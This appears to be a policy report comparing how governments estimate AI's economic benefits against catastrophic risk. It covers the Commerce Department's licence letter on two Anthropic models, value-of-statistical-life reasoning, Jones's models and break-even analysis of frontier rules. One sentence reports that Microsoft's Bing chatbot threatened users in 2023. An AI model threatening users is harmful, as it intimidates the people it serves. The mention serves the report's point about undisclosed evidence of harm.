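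Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order states it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Since the framework is voluntary and comes from the president, officials did not have to analyse its costs or benefits. The White House did comment on the effects of going further, saying on social media that overseeing AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to the law firm King & Spalding. This is a large claim about forgone benefits, but the post gave no estimate of them.

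A voluntary scheme can still delay a product. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. In the earlier illustration of a model worth 10 per cent more to its users, a three-month delay would cost American users about $4 billion. A 30-day delay would cost them about $1.4 billion on the same assumptions. But if the government tested the model while the developer was still doing its own checks, there would be no delay and almost no cost.

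The benefit is even more uncertain. Government testers might find a dangerous ability that the developer had missed, or confirm what the developer already knew. Officials could estimate the benefit later by recording how often the tests changed a release and what the developer fixed, though they would probably keep some test results secret.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took the much more forceful step of requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company, and that the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled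 both models, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but Reuters saw a copy. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had written that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In late June he judged the safeguards adequate and allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the arrangement part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back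 online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). A letter to one company is also outside OIRA's review, and it would probably not need to go to Congress under the test that government auditors apply. No published account of the letter mentions an estimate of the harm it would avoid or the benefits users would lose.

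The survey evidence on free and paid AI tools allowed a rough estimate of the loss to users. American users valued those tools at $172 billion a year, or about $9 billion for the 19 days from 12 June to 1 July. If a tenth of this value came from people who would have used the two models, and the next-best model was 10 per cent less useful to them, the loss would be about $90 million. This estimate leaves out foreign users, much of the cost to businesses that had started to build products on the models, and the effect on later investment if companies now expect the government to withdraw models without warning. The effect on investment could easily be the largest cost.

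The harm avoided is harder to estimate because it depends on what foreign intelligence services could have done with the models during those 19 days that they could not do with other models. If the pause only delayed their access, the benefit was probably small. It could be much greater if the letter led Anthropic to add safeguards it would otherwise have left out. Axios reported that Anthropic committed to work with the government on standards and releases, but the second letter did not include details of this work.

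There is a good argument for acting before doing an economic analysis. An official who believes that a foreign service is about to exploit a model cannot wait six months for one, and advance notice can defeat the purpose of a control. BIS gave a similar reason for enforcing the earlier chip rules before public comment ended, saying that buyers might otherwise stockpile the chips. But urgency excuses the lack of an estimate only for the first few weeks. After restoring access, the department could have published one with the secret parts removed and used it to decide when to send such a letter again.

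### Growth figures and the cost of differing state laws

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers does work on the benefits of AI. In January 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and considers whether it could open a similar gap between leading countries and the rest. Like the growth figures in the British strategies, the paper gives a reason to want AI in general but doesn't estimate what any one decision would cost.

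The administration has used a similar argument against state laws. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump complained that a patchwork of 50 different regimes makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The order did not estimate the added cost. A useful estimate would compare the cost of following all the state laws with the cost of following one national law that gave the same protection. If the federal government overrides the state laws without replacing them, companies save the full cost of compliance and the public loses all the protection those laws gave, but companies' accounts would show only the savings.

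### California's estimates

California requires a detailed economic assessment of any state regulation with an impact of more than $50 million in a year. The California Privacy Protection Agency had to produce one for rules that make businesses audit their cybersecurity, assess risks to privacy and give people certain rights when software makes important decisions about them. In 2024 the agency estimated that the rules would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. It estimated the benefits at $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036.

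The monetised benefits came from a predicted reduction in cybercrime. The agency did not put a value on fairer decisions about jobs or loans, so the rules on automated decisions appear mainly as a cost. The benefit figure for 2036 is very hard to believe, even allowing for unreported crime and fast-growing losses. The agency predicted that its rules would save one state four times the total internet crime losses that the FBI recorded for the whole United States in 2024, which were about $16.6 billion.

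The assessment was still useful. Opponents could see which duties were expensive and argue about them, and in 2025 the agency narrowed the rules, especially those on automated decisions. Its estimate of the first-year cost fell to about $1.2 billion. Critics can also replace the implausible benefit estimate with a better one, which they cannot do with the letter to Anthropic. If the rules cost $1.2 billion a year and prevented even a tenth of the cybercrime that the agency predicted for 2036, their benefits would easily exceed their cost.

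California's law on frontier models, SB 53, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The legislature passed it as a statute in September 2025, so it didn't need the detailed economic assessment that California requires for regulations written by agencies. Legislative committees examine what a bill would cost the state government before it passes, but they leave out most of what developers would spend and any catastrophe the law might prevent. As a result, the state's economic analysis was much more thorough for cybersecurity audits than for frontier models.

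### Whether regulatory review suits catastrophic risk

In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, Livermore (2022) argues that the main weakness of cost-benefit analysis is procedural. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews what agencies propose but has little influence over what they choose to work on. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore stop or improve a bad rule, but it rarely prompts an agency to write a good one, and an agency that ignores a risk does not have to show that ignoring it was worthwhile.

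This would do little damage if agencies always regulated as much as they could, since review would then remove the excess, but Livermore doubts that they do. To regulate, an agency has to collect evidence, answer public comments and defend its rule in court, where it can lose after years of work. It can avoid all of this by not regulating, and courts very rarely force an agency to act.

Livermore gives three reasons why agencies are especially likely to neglect catastrophes. No agency had clear responsibility for advanced AI when he wrote. Most of the people at risk live abroad or in the future and cannot vote in American elections. People also find small probabilities hard to think about, even though they add up over time. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of an asteroid strike each year amounts to about 5 per cent over 50,000 years. Livermore accepts that people also often overestimate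 vivid or frightening dangers.

The events of 2026 fit only part of Livermore's argument. The government no longer ignores frontier AI, and in June it acted within days of a model's release, but the review process still had no part in the decision. Livermore was worried that risks go unanalysed because the government does nothing. The letter to Anthropic shows that officials can also act on a frontier risk without analysing it.

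He proposes that OIRA lead a government-wide review of catastrophic risks, with public comment, and look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. These could include research funding or new legislation as well as regulation. There are smaller precedents. Under President George W. Bush, OIRA sent about a dozen public letters asking agencies to act, and one of them helped bring about labels for trans fats in food. Under President Obama, a similar exercise found several hundred existing rules to change or repeal, with promised savings of billions of dollars. But OIRA is short of staff, and its orders to cut regulatory costs may discourage it from looking for new rules to recommend.

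Another worry is that the method favours AI developers, because the costs of slowing innovation are easier to count than disasters avoided. A researcher who investigated this in 2024 started with that concern and came to doubt it, but did not test directly for bias. The study instead followed a hypothetical rule on frontier AI through each stage where its analysis could block it. Agencies often write the analysis after they have decided on the rule. Only about 6 per cent of the rules OIRA reviews are withdrawn, and the office seldom blocks a rule that the president wants. Courts overturn about 30 per cent of challenged rules, but mostly for legal or procedural faults. They generally accept a benefit described in words if the agency explains why it could not quantify it.

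These findings are only partly reassuring. The study relied on a small number of interviews, expressed a lot of uncertainty, and was written under an administration that was fairly willing to regulate. It warned that a future limit on regulatory costs could become a more serious obstacle than the analysis, and the ten-for-one order introduced such a limit a few months later. If the method rarely stops rules that the White House wants, better estimates of harm are also unlikely to get rules adopted that it does not want.

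## Putting growth and catastrophic risk in the same units

Governments measure growth in money and catastrophes in deaths, so to compare them they need a way to convert one into the other. For road safety and pollution, they already use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they assign to each death avoided when a policy slightly reduces many people's risk of dying. Several economists have applied this approach to AI to work out how much risk faster growth would justify and how much would be worth spending on safety. Officials in Britain, the EU, Australia and the United States do not appear to have used it for a rule on frontier models.

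### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. On average one fewer of them dies, and together they pay $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks spread over many people, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person.

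Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or observe what they do, such as buying smoke alarms or demanding extra pay for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

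The British value is much lower. According to Hansard (2002), a transport minister valued each death prevented on the roads or railways at £1.14 million in 2000 prices. The transport department now lists its values in the UK government's *TAG data book*. If the value has risen as fast as income per head, which has more than doubled in cash terms since 2000, it is now about £2.5 million.

At $10 million per life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death from AI is worth $100,000 a person. This is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000, but it buys protection for decades of remaining life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reasons that if the danger is 10 to 20 years away, paying 5 to 10 per cent of income a year could be appropriate, provided the money removed the risk. For comparison, he notes that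 Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 per cent, though he accepts that this may not have been the right amount.

### Where the probabilities come from

There has never been an AI catastrophe, so estimates of the risk come from surveys and personal judgement rather than past cases. Most concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10 per cent.

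Individual experts disagree far more than this suggests. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list estimates from 0 per cent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky). They cite research that finds two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

Other estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, the forecasting website Metaculus and the AI Futures Project, which proposes ways to slow frontier development.

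| Source of estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | Existential catastrophe from AI | Varies with the question | 5% or 10% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from AI | To 2070 | Over 10% |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | To 2100 | About 8% |
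| AI Futures Project | Irreversible loss of control over AI | 18 months of very rapid progress | 75% |

The period a risk estimate covers matters as much as the percentage. If Ord's 10 per cent were spread evenly over the century, the risk in the next decade would be about 1 per cent. Estimates also differ in the events they cover. A survey of existential risk would count an outcome in which people survived but lost control of their future, but a calculation based on the value of a statistical life would leave it out, because that value covers only deaths.

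The estimates themselves may be unreliable. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that researchers' answers about AI in an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording. Metaculus forecasters may be too optimistic, because if humanity died out, they would not lose points for having predicted survival.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simpler of its two versions, society chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society should stop when

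*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For Americans today it is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and less need of extra goods.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. Then *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should use the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if *γ* is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3.

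| *γ* | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, *g*/*δ* is 5, below the threshold of 6, and society should not use the AI at all. So a difference of one percentage point, far smaller than the disagreement among experts, can change how long society should use the AI from 40 years to zero.

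The other version treats AI as a single gamble. Everyone dies at once with probability *δ*, or growth is faster for ever. The highest risk worth accepting is

*δ** = 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI)

where *U* is the total value of present and future life. With *γ* at 2 and Jones's other inputs, it works out, per person alive today, as

*U* = 7 / (0.01 + *m*) − 1 / (0.01 + *m* + *g*)

Here *m* is the yearly death rate and *g* is the growth rate. The 7 is the most that a year of life can be worth to someone, however rich they are, and the second term is what people lose because their consumption is limited. Without AI, the death rate and the discount rate (net of births) are both 1 per cent and growth is 2 per cent, so *U* is 350 − 25, or 325. With 10 per cent growth, *U* is 350 − 8, or about 342. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 per cent.

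| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With *γ* at 2, even infinite consumption is worth only a 7.1 per cent risk, because it can add no more than the missing 25. If *γ* is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite value and justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. Growiec and Prettner find in their own model that society would often prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human labour if it cannot remove the extinction risk. As in Jones's model, this result can reverse if the value of consumption has no limit.

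Longer lives make a much larger difference because they are in the same units as the risk. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and people would accept a considerable chance of an early death in exchange for another century. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, lowering the discount rate, which gives more weight to the future, reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if they get longer.

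Official growth estimates are far below 10 per cent a year. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual growth. If that lasted ten years, the same formula would give a highest acceptable risk of about 0.25 to 0.8 per cent with *γ* at 2, or 0.5 to 1.7 per cent with *γ* at 1. The growth that governments cite would therefore be far too small to justify the 5 per cent risk in the researchers' survey. A large improvement in health might justify that risk, but governments have not estimated one.

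These thresholds apply to a choice between adopting AI now and never having it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. Most proposed rules for frontier models are closer to a delay than to a permanent ban, so they could be justified even if AI as a whole were worth the risk.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones's later model assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks what share of national income, *s*, people should spend on making it safer. The best share satisfies

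*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption and is about 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

Effectiveness itself changes with spending, so the full model also needs an equation for the risk:

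risk = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀e^(−*αx*)

The starting risk is *δ*₀, spending can remove at most a share *φ* of it, and *α* sets how quickly the risk falls as spending *x* rises. In the main case, *δ*₀ is 1 per cent, *φ* is a half, the danger arrives after ten years, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Optimal spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

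| Change from the main case | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |

The United States spends about 3.5 per cent of GDP on all research and development, so it is doubtful that safety research could absorb 15.8 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly varied inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of them, so a smaller positive amount was best in fewer than 2 per cent.

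Roughly speaking, spending nothing is best when

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, and *W* is what people would pay to remove that risk, in years of income. In the main case their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. With a starting risk of 0.1 per cent it would be 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

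Jones has no measurements for *ξ*, but he told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and suggested at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion using methods that American agencies already use. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

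1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At the lowest official value of $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting for ten years at 7 per cent reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

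About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans alive today, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

Their inputs lean towards caution except for the most important one, the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. They support it by imagining 1,000 worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one, which is an informed guess. Only about $10 billion of the money would go to AI. That part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

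### Slower adoption and limits on pace

A government can also reduce risk by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. They measure the harm in lost output instead of lives. A sector should switch once

yearly gain > chance that a disaster arrives this year × chance of being unable to switch back × resulting loss

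In their example, there is initially a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever occur, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the chance that one will ever occur, to about 8 per cent after 20 years and about 3 per cent after 40. The harm is one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have switched cannot go back.

In the model, if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60. Adoption is slower in the second case because a more capable technology also does more damage, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with a very prosperous future. When the possible damage is small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

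The 40 and 60 years depend on the example's assumptions and should not be read as a timetable. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses almost no benefit at first. The example also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that if people learn from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals harms sooner, especially if the adoption can be reversed. This argument applies better to faulty recruitment software than to an irreversible loss of control.

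*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, November 2026) models something closer to a rule on frontier developers. A regulator promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1 per cent a month and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. The limit on delay matters because a rival country might otherwise catch up. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that 18 months of development at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk.

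To keep the first promise, the developer must make its final model 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. If it used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months before the deadline. The developer can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. In practice, the research would have to be somewhat more productive than that, because the developer also needs computing power to build the model.

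One policy is to do safety research first and then develop the model at the original speed. If safety research is just productive enough for this policy to keep both promises, an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe remains and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan warns that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The results also depend on the starting risk. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), shifting computing power from customers to safety lowers the risk from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent.

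### How much risk a rule would have to remove

Gan does not convert the lost services and the lower risk into one unit. Break-even analysis can do this, using the value of a prevented death:

required cut in each person's risk of death = cost of the rule / (value of a prevented death × population)

This British example is an illustration, not an official estimate. In DSIT's medium case, the share of firms using AI grows by about 25 per cent a year, so a rule that delayed adoption by three months would leave that share 5.4 per cent lower than it would have been. This would take £6.4 billion off the £117 billion that AI adds to output in 2030. At £2.5 million per death, the rule would have to prevent 2,560 deaths to make up for the loss. Among 69 million people, this is a cut of 0.0037 percentage points in each person's risk of dying that year, or about 1 in 27,000. The figure would be 1 in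 22,000 at £2 million per death and 1 in 32,000 at £3 million.

The required cut in the probability of a disaster depends heavily on how many people it would kill.

| Deaths in Britain if the disaster happens | Required cut in its probability |
|---|---|
| 69 million (everyone) | 0.0037 percentage points |
| 690,000 (1 in 100) | 0.37 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 26 percentage points |

A rule that cost £6.4 billion would be easy to justify if it made extinction even slightly less likely. It would be hard to justify as protection against a disaster that killed 10,000 people, unless that disaster also caused great economic damage, as a cyberattack on the power grid might.

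The £6.4 billion is the loss in 2030 alone. On the same assumptions, the annual loss would grow from about £3 billion in 2027 to £16 billion in 2034, for a total of about £65 billion over those eight years, before discounting. To offset that total, the rule would have to lower each person's risk of death over the period by about 0.04 percentage points.

A frontier rule need not delay adoption, because firms could keep adopting existing models while a developer tested a new one. Other obstacles seem to matter more. The UK government found that 71 per cent of firms cited a lack of identified uses as a barrier to adoption and 60 per cent cited limited skills. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* reports that most businesses that worry about data security or accuracy deploy AI without delay. Some firms also cite uncertain regulation, so an unclear rule could still slow adoption. To break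 even, a rule that caused no delay and cost developers £50 million would have to prevent only 20 deaths, a cut in risk of about 1 in 3.5 million per person.

The same method can complete Gan's comparison. If AI services were worth £117 billion a year to Britain, losing 13 per cent of five years' value would cost £76 billion. To break even, the policy would have to lower the risk of everyone dying by 0.044 percentage points, whereas in Gan's scenario it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 67 points. AI as capable as the scenario describes would be worth far more, but even at 100 times the value, the required cut would be only 4.4 points. The policy's value therefore depends mainly on whether the starting risk is anywhere near 75 per cent.

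### Weaknesses in the method and possible replies

The probabilities are weakly supported, and more data of the usual kind may not help. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a drug damages the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and only has to estimate how often it will happen. With frontier AI, nobody can list all the harmful events whose probabilities need estimating. The paper suggests that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurers independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta.

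Break-even analysis partly addresses the uncertainty in these probabilities, because it only requires judging whether a rule would reduce risk by more than a threshold. Someone who puts the chance of extinction this decade at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 10 per cent can both support a rule that must cut that chance by 0.0037 percentage points to break even. Someone who puts it at one in a million cannot, because the rule would have to remove more risk than they believe exists. Break-even analysis does not settle whether such uncertain probabilities should guide policy at all.

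The effect of a particular rule is even harder to know than the total risk. Jones assumes that spending works, Shulman and Thornley judge that it would, and Gan treats it as unknown. A testing rule might catch a dangerous model, only create paperwork, or even increase the risk if development moved to a less careful country. A low threshold does not solve this problem, because almost any rule can pass if its supporters may simply assume that it reduces the chance of extinction by 1 in 27,000. Officials should at least be able to explain which disaster the rule would prevent and how. They could check parts of that explanation by, for example, planting known dangerous abilities in models and counting how many the tests detect.

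Multiplying the value of one life by the whole population may also be unreliable when the risk is large. The evidence for that value comes from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and people can afford to pay in proportion to risks that small. At a 50 per cent risk, each American would have to pay $5 million, which few people have. Jones's spending model allows for this by making each dollar more valuable as people give up more of their consumption. The British illustration largely avoids the problem because the risk is 1 in 27,000 and the cost is about £93 per resident.

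The method also faces a moral objection. It treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's risk is the same. Many people would consider extinction much worse, since nobody would survive to rebuild and no later generations would exist. Jones accepts that this view could justify more caution than his thresholds imply. Shulman and Thornley reply that governments can justify much more spending on prevention without settling the question, because protecting people already alive is reason enough. If British officials valued everyone in the world equally, instead of counting only UK residents, the cut in extinction risk needed to justify the spending would be more than 100 times smaller.

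## Whether unequal rigour biases policy

Governments have clearly applied different standards of evidence to AI's benefits and risks. Some of that difference may be fair, because some claims have better evidence. Even an unfair difference would have little effect on policy if ministers had decided before they saw any figures.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What officials valued in money | Who estimated it | Range given? | Compared with | Outside review | Later check |
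|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, £47 billion a year | All extra output from AI | IMF, converted by the government | Top only | No AI | None published | None, but the IMF now expects about half as much |
| UK, £400 billion | All extra output from AI | Public First, paid by Google | No | No AI | None published | None |
| UK, up to £140 billion | All extra output from AI | DSIT, using OECD rates | Yes, but not in the press release | No AI, though the baseline may include some | None published | Too early |
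| UK public sector, £45 billion | Staff time and cash savings | Government digital review | Yes, as a share of spending | Current ways of working | Peer review promised | Staff surveys on one tool |
| EU AI Act, 2021 | Compliance and inspections | Commission, using a study it ordered | Yes | No law, allowing for existing practice | Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Planned for 2029 |
| EU Digital Omnibus, 2025 | Savings on compliance | Commission | Yes | The Act on its original timetable | Not by the Board | Not before 2029 |
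| Australia, A$116 billion | All extra output from AI | Productivity Commission | Only for other studies | No AI | Public submissions | Too early |
| US export rule on chips and models, 2025, and letter to Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing | – | – | – | – | – |
| California privacy rules | Compliance and avoided cybercrime | State privacy agency | Not in the headline totals | No new rules | Public comment | Too early |

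In their strategies, governments estimated everything AI might add to output, but their regulatory analyses mostly covered the cost of paperwork and inspections. Only California estimated the value of the harm its rules would prevent, and its estimate was hard to believe. None of the analyses estimated what users would lose if a rule delayed or removed a product.

A regulatory analysis that omits both the avoided harm and the lost products is not necessarily biased, since the two omissions bias the result in opposite directions. The imbalance appears when ministers look outside the analysis. They will find a figure for the benefits published by their own government (£140 billion or A$116 billion), but no official total for the harm, only probabilities from surveys and individual experts.

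Money probably explains part of this. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all paid for estimates of AI's benefits, and few organisations with similar budgets have a reason to pay for estimates of the harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that companies also control much of the evidence about harm. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

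### What environmental regulation shows about missing benefits

Officials left benefits out of their analyses long before AI. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, examined 45 analyses of major rules by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which many people regard as the best American agency at this work. In 80 per cent of them, the EPA lacked the data to quantify benefits that it had itself described as actually or potentially important, significant or substantial. When it analysed arsenic in drinking water, for example, it left out five of the seven cancers that arsenic can cause. For a rule on mercury from power plants, the only direct health benefit of less mercury that it valued was higher IQ in children whose mothers had eaten recreationally caught fish from American waters.

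Agencies other than the EPA have the same problem. In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), Masur and Posner examined 106 analyses from American agencies. According to Sinden, they found that only two fully quantified both costs and benefits, and 36 quantified no benefits. Andrea Renda, who later led the cost study for the AI Act, found in 2006 that the European Commission had put a monetary value on at least some benefits in only 28 per cent of its first 70 impact assessments. The empty benefit column in the AI Act's assessment was therefore fairly normal for the Commission.

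Leaving a benefit unquantified does not necessarily weaken a rule. The Commission proposed the AI Act although it could not quantify the protection, so officials evidently gave that protection some weight. But the weight officials give an unquantified benefit is not fixed. Four years later, the Commission weighed the loss of the same protection against several hundred million euros of savings and chose the savings. The two documents do not show whether officials had changed their view of the protection or just stopped thinking about it.

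The clearest recent example of unequal rigour comes from air pollution regulation. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, but it continued to estimate what rules cost companies. It argued that its earlier benefit estimates had given the public "false precision and confidence", according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, note that the first analysis under the new policy contained only six lines on uncertainty about costs, where the agency concluded that its cost estimates might be too high. Hubbell used to lead the EPA's work on health benefits and so has a stake in the argument, but readers can check the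 line count in the EPA's analysis.

Such a change can have an enormous effect. In *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, Robinson cites a 2024 standard for fine particles that the EPA expected to cost about $590 million in 2032 and to bring benefits of over $22 billion. Without the health estimates, the rule would appear to cost $590 million and bring no measurable benefit. The rule would be clearly worthwhile even if the true benefits were a tenth of the estimate.

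The comparison with AI is limited because the EPA discarded good evidence from decades of research on the link between fine particles and early death. Officials who leave AI catastrophes out of a total have no comparable evidence, but they could still state how large the harm would have to be for the rule to break even, which hardly any have done.

### Whether officials overstate the cost of rules

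If officials leave out benefits and overestimate costs, rules will look worse than they are. Researchers have checked past cost estimates against what companies actually spent. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, found that agencies had overestimated the total cost of 12 of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and underestimated it for six.

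There are good reasons to expect agencies to overstate the costs of regulation. Officials usually assume that companies will use existing technology, and companies then look for something cheaper. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 EPA rules and found that for nearly 70 per cent of them, companies had complied in substantially different ways from those the agency expected. Consultation may add to the error, because an industry will complain if an estimate is too low but has little reason to object if it is too high. However, Fraas and colleagues call the older evidence that agencies overstate costs "largely suggestive", because many of the studies were unpublished and covered overlapping sets of rules.

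Agencies have overestimated benefits too. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) compared forecasts with results for a varied group of federal rules, counting a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25 per cent.

| | Overestimated | Underestimated | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs (8 comparisons) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Benefits or effectiveness (18 comparisons) | 10 | 6 | 2 |

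The errors differ by type of rule. Five of the six overestimates of cost concern energy standards for household appliances, whose benefits officials underestimated. For air and water pollution rules, officials overestimated the benefits or effectiveness in nine of 12 comparisons. Harrington and colleagues offer one explanation for why officials often overestimate both costs and benefits: when a rule cuts pollution by less than expected, companies spend less and the public gains less.

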